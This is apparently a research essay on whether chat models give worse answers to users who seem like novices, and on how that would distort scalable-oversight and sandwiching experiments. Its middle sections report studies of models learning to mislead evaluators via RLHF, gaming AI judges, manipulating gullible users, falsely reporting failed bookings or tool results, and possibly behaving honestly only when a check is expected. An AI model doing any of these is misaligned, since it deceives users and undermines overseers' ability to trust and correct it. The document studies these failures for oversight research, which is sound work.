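In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), forty students of chemistry, computer science or business worked on tasks in all three fields with a chatbot and rated their own expertise for each query, 1,270 in all. Four earlier methods of predicting these ratings were off by 1.16 to 1.35 levels on average. Just over half of the ratings were "novice", and based on the published counts, always guessing "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95. One of the four methods, which looked at a whole session, placed most users in the middle of the scale. A chat model with the same tendency would give many novices the answer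 it gives to people of average knowledge, which would weaken any perceived-overseer effect.

Park and colleagues did much better by giving GPT-4.1 ten earlier queries from the same person, each labeled with that person's own rating. The average error fell to 0.49 levels, and to 0.40 when they added data on how the person typed. An ordinary chat model gets neither the labels nor the typing data. The improvement still suggests that the text contains some information about expertise, although the labels alone reveal a lot about a person's usual level.

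A model may also react to signs of expertise that it can't report. Chen and colleagues note that language models are unreliable at describing how they arrived at an answer, and asking GPT-4o to name a person's level of expertise tests only what it can put into words. Most likely, models recognize expertise weakly from one message and better over a long conversation. If so, any cause of the effect that depends on recognizing a novice would matter more in free chat than in a protocol with one short question.

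### Continuing the text around such a speaker

One possible cause is that language models, before they are trained as assistants, learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In those documents, the way a question is written is related to the quality of the reply. A beginner's question on a hobby forum often gets replies from other beginners, while a question that uses the vocabulary of a specialty is more likely to get one from a specialist. A model that learned this pattern could give a beginner the kind of answer that usually follows a beginner's question, mistakes included. Later training as an assistant would have to override this tendency, and might do so incompletely.

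This is still a conjecture. The persona results fit it, especially the replies in which Claude 3 Opus spoke as the user in rural dialect, but other causes could produce the same scores. If the conjecture is right, the extra errors should be popular misconceptions. But GPT-4 did about equally well for both people in each matched pair on TruthfulQA, which targets such misconceptions. A better test would compare a model's answers to the same personas before and after its assistant training. If the conjecture is right, the effect should shrink as training moves the model away from plain prediction.

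In an oversight experiment, this cause would lower accuracy from the first message, before the participant expressed any opinion. Wording would matter more than the reason for asking. A participant who pasted in the exam question word for word should get a better answer than one who rephrased it casually, even if both versions contained the same facts. The model-alone baseline would also benefit from the exam wording, because the text that follows an exam question is often a correct answer.

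### Simplifying and withholding with good intentions

A model may leave exceptions out of its answer to a user who seems new to a subject, as a teacher might in a first lesson, without trying to deceive anyone. It may also refuse or refer the user elsewhere if the information seems risky for a novice to use. This happens only if the model takes the user for a novice, training has favored answers suited to novices, and those answers lack something that the full answer contains.

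The middle step is easy to explain, because people like answers pitched at their level. In Park and colleagues' study, users rated answers from 1 to 5, and ordinary answers averaged 3.71 while answers written for the user's reported level of expertise averaged 4.36. A company that trains a model on such ratings will reinforce the tailoring. But the ratings measured satisfaction, and a novice may be satisfied with an answer that omits an important qualification.

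People usually see only one version of an answer, so they can't tell whether a fuller one was available. Chen and colleagues' participants were an exception because they had a dashboard that showed the model's assumptions about them and let them change those assumptions. One participant saw answers become much shorter after changing the education level or socioeconomic status. Three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

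Of the proposed causes, well-meant tailoring has the most support in recent models. It fits the findings that models refer novices to doctors more often and that Claude Opus 4.6 gave a taper schedule to a psychiatrist but withheld it from a patient. Developers may also strengthen it on purpose. Cao and Huang want assistants to find out what the user knows before answering. They report that their method, which asks 1.2 questions on average, makes estimates of the user's expertise nearly three times as accurate. An assistant built this way would answer novices and experts differently.

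The effect of a simpler explanation on an oversight experiment depends on the task. On a question with four options and one correct answer, a simpler explanation can still lead to the right choice. The loss should be larger when questions depend on an exception or a technical condition, and when the participant has to write a complete document instead of choosing an option. Participants could recover much of what is missing by asking for more detail, if they suspect something is missing.

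Simplification can also improve oversight. Cao and Huang point out that technical detail can overwhelm novices, and a weak overseer who can follow an argument has a better chance of finding the flaw in it. So simplification could both reduce the information a participant receives and raise the share of answers the participant gets right.

### Agreeing with mistakes that novices make more often

Novices hold more wrong beliefs than experts do, and some novices state these beliefs in their messages. A sycophantic model that agrees with whatever it is told will then make more errors with novices, even if it treats everyone the same. Although this is not a perceived-overseer effect, it can look like one in the results.

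Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured when current models give in to pressure from a user. They tested eight models on 200 items, with extended reasoning switched off. The user asked a question in the first message, then insisted more and more firmly on a particular answer in the next three. That answer was wrong whenever the item had a known answer. They counted how often the model had adopted the user's answer by its last reply, excluding conversations where it gave that answer at the start.

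Models adopted the user's wrong answer in only 1.3% of conversations about established facts. On logic puzzles, they did so in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue refuted the answer and in 29.7% when refuting it took at least four clues (the hard puzzles). They mostly gave in when they did not reliably know the right answer. On the hard puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not reliably solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. Two of the models were also run at maximum reasoning effort, and their rates on the hard puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

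Sandwiching relies on questions that a model gets wrong when simply asked. The model is also most likely to adopt a participant's wrong guess on these questions, particularly if it answers without reasoning first. Participants had many chances to mislead the 2022 assistant, and would have fewer with a strong reasoning model of late 2026.

A model's deference might also depend on who seems to be speaking. It might go along with a beginner to be kind, or correct a beginner more readily than a professor because the beginner is more likely to be wrong. Yang and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a large difference. Repeating the wrong answer led models to adopt it in 15.0% of conversations, and logical fallacies, including appeals to authority, were slightly less effective. But the study varied how the user applied pressure, and appealing to authority is different from writing like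 an expert.

If sycophancy causes the model's errors in an oversight experiment, those errors should match guesses that the participant had already expressed, and they should be rare among participants who ask open questions. A novice's first message should get as good an answer as an expert's if it contains no opinion. A model that answers novices worse because of how they write would show none of these patterns, so the experiment's transcripts can help distinguish the two causes.

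### Training on feedback from people who cannot check

If evaluators cannot check answers, RLHF can teach a model to sound right instead of being right, but this alone would affect every user. For weak overseers to get worse answers than strong ones, the model must also learn to recognize people who reward convincing errors and give those errors only to them. Different experiments address these two steps.

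Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the first in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to questions about QuALITY stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. The question-answering model's reward came from a second model that predicted human approval, trained in one version on judgments of similar arguments and in another on general chat preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

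Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often their verdicts were wrong and how often they accepted an incorrect output.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before | Incorrect outputs accepted, after |
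|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs hardly rose. When the reward came from judgments of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

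The experiment has a serious flaw, at least as evidence about normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories were cut so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the story at all. Neither the model nor the reward model had the information needed to favor the truth, so the model could learn little except persuasion.

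Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the chat-preference reward, giving both sides the full story and using a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they truncated the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which truncation had affected about a third of the problems.

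Wen's team defended the limited information as part of the design, since real evaluators also lack information. That defense has some merit when the question is about weak overseers, because they give rewards that can't be checked against the story. But in a sandwiching experiment, the model has the knowledge that the overseer lacks. Training a model on stories it could not read therefore shows little about what a model that knows the answer would learn.

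In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school math problems. Another language model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its verdict was the reward. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, though the judges accepted a growing share of solutions wherever Wang recorded the acceptance rate.

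Results were worst with the weakest judges. Against a one-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept almost everything. Against a seven-billion-parameter judge, accuracy ended where it began, and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Even the strong judge accepted a solution that found the correct picture counts for three people, 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

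Part of the failure came from the models rather than the judges. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model improved by about five points, but the smaller one did not improve detectably. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model they supervised, whereas researchers on scalable oversight worry about the reverse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) proposes debate as a remedy for models gaming AI judges, and leaves its effect on sycophancy and deception to future work.

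In all of these experiments, the model learned one way of behaving for one source of reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users reward different behavior. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations, with other language models playing the users and giving the ratings. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about an urge such as taking drugs or stealing. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background notes described the first group as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the second as independent.

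The model learned to encourage the exploitable users and to advise everyone else properly, even when only 2% of users were exploitable. It also did this when the notes on exploitable users differed in some way other than calling them gullible, so it needed only a cue that predicted which behavior would earn a reward. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to prevent the behavior.

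In another setting, a booking tool failed, and users could see neither the tool nor the error. They tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. When the researchers filtered the lies out of the training data, the model shifted toward talking users out of booking.

The result from Williams and colleagues makes the second step plausible, although they did not vary how much users knew about a subject, and simulated users can't show how often real ones reward harmful answers. If people who can't check an answer reward confident errors, and a model can recognize these people from their messages, the same training could teach it to give those errors mainly to them. Companies that use paid annotators have some protection, because the model usually has no information about the person who will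 rate it and so can't adapt to that person. Williams and colleagues note that this protection doesn't apply when annotators chat with the model themselves, as they did for a widely used Anthropic dataset from 2022.

A model trained into such a habit would give weak overseers more wrong answers on the points they cannot check, while quotations they can look up would stay reliable. The wrong answers would sound at least as good as the right ones, so participants would grow more confident without becoming more accurate. The model-alone baseline might show nothing unusual, because an exam prompt contains no sign of a person who could be fooled.

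### Exploiting an overseer who cannot check

The most worrying possibility is that a model works out that its overseer can't check a claim and uses this to pursue its own aim. The model would need an aim that a false answer serves, a reasonably good idea of what the overseer can verify, and the ability to tell that particular lie without having been rewarded for it in training. The last condition separates strategic exploitation from the habits that Williams and colleagues trained into their models, although the two can be hard to tell apart from behavior alone.

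Some observations involve facts hidden from the user. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on how the company tested the model, describes an automated audit of an early version. Another model played the user and supplied web search results, which were invented news reports that Anthropic, amid a scandal, had shut down its interpretability research, the study of models' inner workings. According to Claude's instructions, the user would not see the search results. Claude ignored the reports and described steady progress in the field as if the search had found this.

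Anthropic thinks the most likely cause is training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or false content in the material a model reads. That training teaches a model to disregard suspicious tool results. Features inside the model that correspond to prompt injection and to ignoring it were active while the model read the reports and wrote its reply. So were features that Anthropic labeled as fake explanations and as holding back one's true thoughts. The evidence supports the prompt injection explanation but doesn't fully rule out concealment. Anthropic reports one other omission of this kind in early versions. An auditor's error had shown Claude two conflicting versions of a file, and Claude mentioned only the harmless one.

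Models can also make false reports about tools without any awareness that the user can't see what the tools returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned no usable value. The agents stated a value anyway in roughly 10% to 14% of cases, depending on the instructions. They did so in about 1% of cases or fewer when the tool reported an error, but in 30% to 47% when it reported success but had blanked out the value for lack of permission. A user who sees only the final reply can't tell what the tool returned in either situation, so a model taking advantage of this would have had no reason to be more honest when the tool reported an error. It looks more like the agents failed to notice that something had gone wrong.

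We can learn very little about the effect of overseers' expertise from these cases, because lacking access to the evidence is different from lacking the knowledge to judge it. The user in Anthropic's audit could not see the search results, so a professor of computer science would have been no more able to catch the false summary than a schoolchild. To show that a model exploits ignorance, researchers would have to keep the hidden information the same, change only how expert the user seems, and find that the model makes more false reports to users who appear to be novices.

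Williams and colleagues come somewhat closer. They compared the reasoning a trained model wrote for the same user with and without the traits of an exploitable person. With those traits, the model justified its harmful advice, usually as being for the user's own good, and was often openly willing to manipulate. But training had already rewarded the advice, and the reasoning may have been a justification after the fact, so this is weak evidence that a model would form such a plan unprompted.

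Strategic exploitation would be the hardest cause to detect in an oversight experiment. A model that would exploit weak overseers should give false answers mainly when it expects no later check, whatever the participant's education or style. Sandwiching always includes a later check, by experts or against an answer key, and its exam questions are easy to recognize as a test. Such a model might therefore answer the participants honestly, and the experiment would find no effect.

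## How could the effect inflate or hide a measured oversight gain?

Whatever its cause, a perceived-overseer effect can change the result of an oversight experiment only through the answers that participants act on. The distortion therefore depends on how often participants rely on the model and on what the researchers compare them with. A simple calculation using scores that Bowman and colleagues published gives a rough idea of its size and direction, but it is an illustration, not an experimental finding.

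### A formula for team accuracy

Suppose participants answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to all the others, a strategy that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggested as a partial explanation for the gain on MMLU. If participants know the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model's accuracy is *m*, then

team accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

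Participants scored 57.2% on MMLU without help, but some of their correct answers were lucky guesses, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Correcting for this puts the share of answers they knew at *k* = (0.572 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.43. The model alone, with the plain prompt, also happened to score 57.2%. With *m* = 0.572, the formula gives a team accuracy of 75.6%. Participants working with the model scored 75.4%.

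Suppose the model is four points less accurate when it seems to be answering a novice. That is about the largest effect consistent with the better persona tests on ordinary factual questions. The model's accuracy falls to 53.2% and the team's to 73.3%. The team loses only 2.3 points because participants rely on the model for 57% of the questions. Participants who knew nothing about the subject would lose all four points.

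The close match between 75.6% and 75.4% does not show that the model responded to participants just as it did to the exam prompt, because other explanations fit the observed score equally well. For example, the model might have been four points worse for participants, who then recovered two points by cross-examining it. The match also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is instead the 65.6% that the model scored under the best prompting method, the formula predicts 80.4%, five points more than participants achieved.

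The formula does less well on other data. On QuALITY, participants' unaided score gives a *k* of about 0.315, and the formula then predicts a team accuracy of 72.0% from the model's score with the plain prompt. The actual figure was 76.8%. In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered questions with two options, scoring 55% before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model scored 75% when asked directly, so the formula predicts about 78%. A seven-point drop in the model's accuracy during conversation would explain the shortfall, but so would participants sometimes rejecting correct answers. The formula is useful for showing how sensitive a result is to the model's accuracy, but we cannot tell from a total score whether that accuracy changed.

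### When people and models find the same questions hard

The formula uses the model's overall accuracy for the questions that participants can't answer, which is only valid if the model does as well on those questions as on the others. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) states a similar assumption for human and AI decisions, that once the correct answer is known, whether the person got it right doesn't help predict whether the model did. The paper describes this as plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and mostly random. Exam questions that non-experts can't answer are different, because obscure facts are hard for people and often for models too.

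Recent data show how far the assumption can fail. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to follow. Committees of three people, deciding by plurality vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Sonnet was right and the committee wrong on 15.5%. So Sonnet was right on only about 41% of the items the committees missed, compared with about 80% of the items they got right.

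Even a much weaker dependence would change the MMLU calculation. Suppose the model scored 47.2% on the questions participants didn't know, ten points below its average. It would then have to score about 70% on the ones they did know. The formula now predicts a team accuracy of 69.9%, so the observed score is 5.5 points higher than simple deference can explain. Those points could come from skillful questioning, or from a model that did better in conversation than on the exam prompt. Overlapping errors also reduce the benefit of assistance in practice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that people gained less from an AI in the task where its mistakes coincided most with theirs.

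The overlap also determines how much of a perceived-overseer effect shows up in the team's score. The loss of 2.3 points assumes that the model gets worse by the same amount on every question. If the whole loss falls on questions that participants can already answer, the team loses nothing, because nobody acts on the worse answers. If all of it falls on the questions they can't answer, the model is seven points worse on those and the team loses the full four points. A model that leaves out exceptions and technical conditions for novices would probably do the most damage on the questions novices can't answer, so a four-point effect could lower the team's score by more than 2.3 points.

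### Four comparisons that the effect can distort

The same change in the model's answers can make an oversight method look better or worse, depending on the comparison. Each comparison below starts with the case where novices get the worse answers.

Sandwiching studies often compare assisted novices with the model-alone baseline. Bowman and colleagues designed their exam prompt to suit a chat assistant without adding information about the task, and nothing in it suggests a struggling participant. If the model does worse for novices, participants start with a weaker assistant than the one the researchers tested, so the comparison understates the gain. In the illustration, the team beats the baseline by 16.1 points instead of 18.4. The understatement is larger if we want to know what participants add to the model's performance when it answers novices. The right baseline would then be 53.2%,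 and the gain 20.1 points.

Baselines can also differ from the participants' assistant for more obvious reasons. Shi and colleagues let their baseline models use search on two factual datasets, but the participants' assistants had no search tool. On one of those datasets, showing people three candidate answers from the assistant lowered their accuracy by 26.3 points. The missing tool may have contributed to this drop, although the comparison can't show by how much.

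Researchers also compare free chat with protocols that hide the participant's wording from the model. A participant might read arguments that the model has already written, or send each question in a fixed form. If hiding the wording restores the model's full accuracy, the same participants score 75.6% instead of 73.3%, even if they judge answers no better. The comparison then overstates the advantage of whatever else the protocol adds, such as a second model or structured questions. The 2.3-point gain is real, because overseers who use the protocol get better answers, but they could get the same gain by having software rewrite their questions in a standard form.

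How much free chat reveals about the user depends on the interface. Recchia and colleagues gave participants a button that sent the original question straight to the model, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants had to paste it in or use their own words. Zhou and colleagues' branching protocol may reveal more about the user than free chat because it includes a "don't know" option. If the model serves inexperienced users worse, a comparison with free chat will understate the value of such a protocol.

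Training participants creates a similar problem. Bowman and colleagues told their participants that earlier ones had found "very detailed and precise questions" helpful. Precise questions can expose a mistaken assumption in the model's answer, but they also make the person asking sound more knowledgeable. If a course taught people only to sound like specialists, and this restored the model's accuracy, their score would rise by 2.3 points and better elicitation would be mistaken for better oversight. Better answers are useful, but Bowman and colleagues also wanted participants to have justified confidence in their answers, and people who have only learned to sound expert are no better at recognizing a wrong one.

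The last comparison is the experts' check of the result in the full sandwiching design. If the experts question the model in their own vocabulary, they may see better behavior than non-experts get, and can then approve a method that has failed. In the illustration, experts would see 57.2% accuracy while novices were getting 53.2%. The difference can be much greater for refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing a sedative. A psychiatrist testing the model would have received the schedule and found nothing wrong.

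Neither of the sandwiching experiments described earlier has this weakness. The first scored the answers participants submitted, and in Zhou and colleagues' study, an evaluator graded the document the model wrote for the non-expert. However, Zhou and colleagues also say that researchers can measure an oversight method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve as supervisors. If the model gives experts better answers, this gap will be too wide, and the method will look worse than it is.

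The table gives the result of each comparison in percentage points, based on the MMLU figures and two assumptions. The first is that the hidden protocol and the course have no other benefit. The second is that the model answers the exam prompt, a hidden participant and a participant who sounds expert the same way it would answer an expert.

| Comparison | No effect | Novices get worse answers | Experts get worse answers |
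|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted novices minus model-alone baseline | 18.4 | 16.1 (gain understated) | 20.7 (gain overstated) |
| Protocol that hides the participant minus free chat | 0 | +2.3 (advantage overstated) | −2.3 (advantage understated) |
| Participants taught to sound expert minus untaught ones | 0 | +2.3 (elicitation passes for oversight) | −2.3 (teaching looks harmful) |
| Model accuracy experts see minus accuracy novices get | 0 | +4.0 (failure hidden) | −4.0 (success hidden) |

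If experts get the worse answers, the biases all reverse. With a baseline of 57.2%, the model would score 61.2% for novices, and the team would reach 77.9%. Participants would appear to add more than they do, and a protocol that hides them from the model would lose the better answers that novices get. Experts who test the model themselves may also reject a method that works for non-experts. This reversal is plausible because several Claude models answered apparent students slightly more accurately than apparent specialists on short factual questions. We can't correct a published gain by adding or subtracting a few points unless we know how the particular model's accuracy varies with the user's apparent expertise.

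The assumption about the exam prompt can also fail. Several biographies made Llama 3 answer science questions worse than it did with no biography, even when the person described was well educated. Such a model would answer assisted participants worse than the baseline prompt, however expert they seemed. The comparison would then understate the gain, and teaching participants to sound expert would not fix it.

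### Better answers and better judgment

Total accuracy depends on both the quality of the model's answers and the participant's judgment, so researchers sometimes look separately at the questions the model gets wrong. A person who answers such a question correctly appears to have caught an error. Shi and colleagues used this approach with a form of assistance in which Google's Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in most of the answers. The committees' overall accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it, but on the items that Gemini got wrong on its own, it was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish what the assistance caused, but the results show that overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors.

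This measure avoids some of the confusion between elicitation and oversight, but a perceived-overseer effect can distort it too. Shi and colleagues classified the items by the answers the model gave on its own, which may differ from what it told the people it was helping. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which participants chose the right answer although the model had answered the direct question incorrectly. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict it later, so those participants had no error to catch. Recchia and colleagues attribute the changed answers to differences in the participants' prompts, randomness in the model's output, or both. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer by combining what it told them, or did both.

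If novices get worse answers, misclassification also occurs in the opposite direction. Suppose the model answers an exam question correctly but gives a participant the wrong answer. A participant who accepts it will seem to have overruled a correct model. One who spots the mistake and chooses correctly will get no credit, because the researchers count the model as right. The analysis would understate how well people catch errors and overstate how often they distrust good advice. To avoid both mistakes, researchers need to record what the model told each participant.

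### Confounder, mediator or effect modifier?

Researchers often call any rival explanation for a result a confound, and a perceived-overseer effect is one in that loose sense. The stricter definition has practical consequences. According to *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, a confounder is associated with both the exposure (the variable whose effect is being studied) and the outcome, but is not on the causal pathway between them. A variable on that pathway is a mediator, and helps explain how the exposure produces the outcome.

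VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, show that a variable can be associated with both the exposure and the outcome without being a confounder, because adjusting for some variables of this kind creates bias. They compare six possible definitions against two requirements: adjusting for all the confounders should remove the confounding, and each confounder should help reduce or eliminate bias in at least some analysis. Only one definition meets both. It defines a confounder as a variable settled before the exposure that belongs to some minimal set of such variables, meaning that adjusting for the whole set removes the confounding but adjusting for only part of it does not.

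The perceived overseer usually fails the first condition of this definition, because the model forms its impression of the overseer after the exposure. In a study of how participants' expertise affects their accuracy, expertise influences how they write, which influences how the model perceives them and how it answers them, and the answers influence their final choice. The perceived overseer is a step along this path and therefore a mediator. If the exposure is instead the protocol, which determines how much of the participant's writing reaches the model, the perceived overseer mediates the protocol's effect.

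The model-alone baseline has no participant, so comparing it with the assisted condition doesn't measure a change in any person. The model receives a participant's messages in the assisted condition and an exam prompt in the baseline. If this difference in input changes the model's accuracy, it accounts for part of the apparent benefit of human supervision. The same applies when comparing free chat with a protocol that hides the participant from the model, if the researchers only want to know what opposing arguments contribute.

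A true confounder can arise when people choose their own protocol. Those who are used to writing in technical language might prefer free chat, while others might prefer a guided series of questions. These habits existed before the choice, and if they also affect both the choice and the answers people get, they confound the comparison between protocols. Comparing separate studies carries the same risk if one recruited law students and another recruited members of the public.

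Researchers normally adjust for confounders, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they set out to measure. Suppose experts score 15 points higher than novices with the same assistant. Adjusting for how expert each person sounded would remove some of the difference that comes from the model's answers. This makes sense for comparing how well people judge identical answers, but not for comparing how well they do with the assistant. Even the first comparison may be wrong after the adjustment. People who know more about a topic both sound more expert and judge answers better, so the analysis may attribute the benefit of their knowledge to the way they sound.

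Expertise can also be an effect modifier, meaning that the effect of something else differs between experts and non-experts. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates effect modification with an invented population in which heart transplants raise the risk of death by 30 percentage points among Romans and not at all among Greeks. Nationality modifies the effect, but it may only stand in for the quality of surgery, which could be better in Greece. Improving surgery in Rome would then remove the difference. In this case, the textbook calls nationality a surrogate modifier and the quality of surgery a causal one.

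Suppose a new oversight protocol helps graduate students but not people without a degree. The model may be giving the second group worse answers. If so, their education is only a proxy for answer quality, and researchers could wrongly conclude that using the protocol takes academic skills. More training in critical thinking would then do little for this group, but changing the model could make the protocol work for everyone.

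### What randomizing participants does and doesn't fix

Random assignment gives each protocol people with the same knowledge, writing habits and patience, apart from chance differences, so none of these can explain why one protocol did better. *Causal Inference* calls this exchangeability, meaning that either group would have had the same average outcome under the same treatment. Randomization therefore removes the confounding that arises when people choose their own protocol. If the groups are large enough, we can also conclude that the assignment caused the difference in accuracy.

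A measured oversight gain does not show which part of the protocol was responsible. Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned half of their 192 participants to read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. On questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, these participants were more accurate than the others. Hearing both sides may have made them more critical, which is the explanation the researchers had in mind. But the participants read the arguments before they typed anything, so their own messages could not have influenced the text, and that may also have helped. Random assignment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who read both sides also read text that did not depend on them.

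A single label can also cover several treatments. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) gives the example of a trial that randomly assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week or not at all. Unknown to the researchers, some ride on flat ground and others on hills. If the terrain matters, cycling has no single effect on weight. The measured effect depends on how many people take each route and how they respond to it, and larger groups would not solve the problem.

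Free chat may likewise be a different treatment for different participants. A participant who pastes in the exam question may get the answer the model gives to an exam prompt, while one who describes the problem informally may get the answer it gives to a beginner. The analogy with cycling is imperfect, because participants partly determine which version they get. If someone would always come across as a beginner, free chat has a well-defined effect on that person. But the average effect across participants depends on how many of them came across that way, and we can't learn that number from a study that records only the protocol and the final answer.

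Schwartz and colleagues recommend defining the hidden versions as separate treatments, so that flat rides and hilly rides become two conditions, but warn that a narrower definition makes the result harder to generalize. An experiment that gave everyone the same wording would remove the variation in how participants come across, but it would no longer test free chat as people use it.

Randomizing participants does not remove the distortion from any of the four comparisons in the table. The model-alone baseline has no participants to randomize. Researchers can randomly assign people to a protocol that hides them or to a course that makes them sound expert, but the assignment then changes the model's answers. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise for the final check by experts, but they could have experts check conversations that non-experts have already had. The experts would then see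 the answers that non-experts received.

Even a well-randomized result applies only to the participants and the model in the experiment. *Causal Inference* explains that an average effect is specific to a population with a particular mix of effect modifiers. In an oversight experiment, the average gain also depends partly on how the model treats different users. If a company switched to a model that adapts its answers more strongly to the user, it could therefore see a different gain, even with the same people, questions and protocol.

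## Is there any sign of the effect when non-experts talk to the model?

Persona tests show how a model responds to a description of a user. In sandwiching experiments and similar studies, people (or models simulating them) ask for help with something they don't fully understand. If models give such users worse answers, these experiments should show some sign of it.

But four ordinary causes would produce similar results. Non-experts may leave out facts that the model needs, state mistaken beliefs that the model then adopts, or trust wrong answers that an expert would doubt. They may also fail mostly on questions that are hard for everyone, including the model. None of the experiments below kept the messages the same and varied only how expert their author seemed, so we have to weigh each result against these causes. For the most part, these causes explain the results well enough without a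 perceived-overseer effect.

### What the first assistant could see

In the 2022 experiment, the assistant learned about participants only from what they typed. MMLU conversations began empty, while QuALITY conversations began with a message containing the story and a request to read it. The wording of that message was the same in both published examples.

Bowman and colleagues published two randomly chosen MMLU conversations, and one shows how much a participant could reveal about their expertise. The question was about a land deed that limited later building to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. The participant pasted in the scenario and asked, "What is the stipulation in the will an example of?", mistaking the deed for a will. The assistant did not mention the mistake and correctly called the restriction a restrictive covenant, which was not one of the four options.

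The participant then reset the conversation and asked what a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment are. These questions gave the assistant good evidence that the participant had no legal training. When asked which term fitted a restriction on lot size, it correctly chose the negative covenant. After another reset, the participant pasted in the scenario with all four options, and the assistant gave the same answer without that evidence. The signs of inexperience did not make the assistant's answer worse here, though a single conversation proves little.

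Such evidence was scarce on MMLU because participants reset the conversation so often. They sent about five messages per question, spread over about three conversations, so the assistant usually had only one or two messages to go on. In the other published example, a participant used three separate conversations to ask why the sociologist Max Weber called all knowledge "value-relevant", first as an open question, then as an unfinished sentence and finally with the lettered options. The last version was nearly identical to the exam prompt the researchers used for the model-alone baseline.

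A reset also erases the assistant's earlier mistakes, which it tended to defend. If answers improved after resets, we could not tell whether they improved because the assistant no longer had an impression of the participant or because it no longer had a wrong answer to defend.

On QuALITY, participants hardly ever reset the conversation, so the assistant could still see everything they had written. But these participants lacked time to read the story, not specialist knowledge. A professor of literature who had not read it would have asked much the same questions, so the assistant had little chance to tell an expert from a novice.

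Bowman and colleagues had the impression that simple questioning strategies led the model to argue for the correct answer more often than it chose it in the baseline tests. If so, talking to non-experts improved its answers on balance. A perceived-overseer effect could still have been hidden by the larger benefit of asking the model to reason step by step. Participants also noticed the model going along with their misunderstandings, but the researchers did not count these cases, so we don't know how many wrong answers began with a participant's mistake.

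In the published failure, about the 1939 leadership experiment, the participant's true-or-false questions were complete and expressed no opinion, but the assistant still got the answer wrong. In one conversation, it said that the laissez-faire style had produced the least work and the autocratic style moderate results. In the next, it called the authoritarian style the least effective. The participant's cross-examination had exposed a contradiction, but the participant still accepted the assistant's conclusion. Overtrust explains that choice, but not why the assistant was wrong.

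### Longer conversations and more mistakes

If a model gives worse answers as it learns how little a participant knows, accuracy should fall as conversations get longer. Recchia and colleagues found this pattern on MMLU when they reanalyzed the 2022 data and a replication by the same team. The table shows the average number of messages participants sent per question and how each additional message changed the odds of a correct final answer.

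| Data | Messages, correct answers | Messages, incorrect answers | Change in odds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | × 0.93 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 | × 0.85 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | × 1.00 (not significant) |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 | × 0.87 (not significant) |

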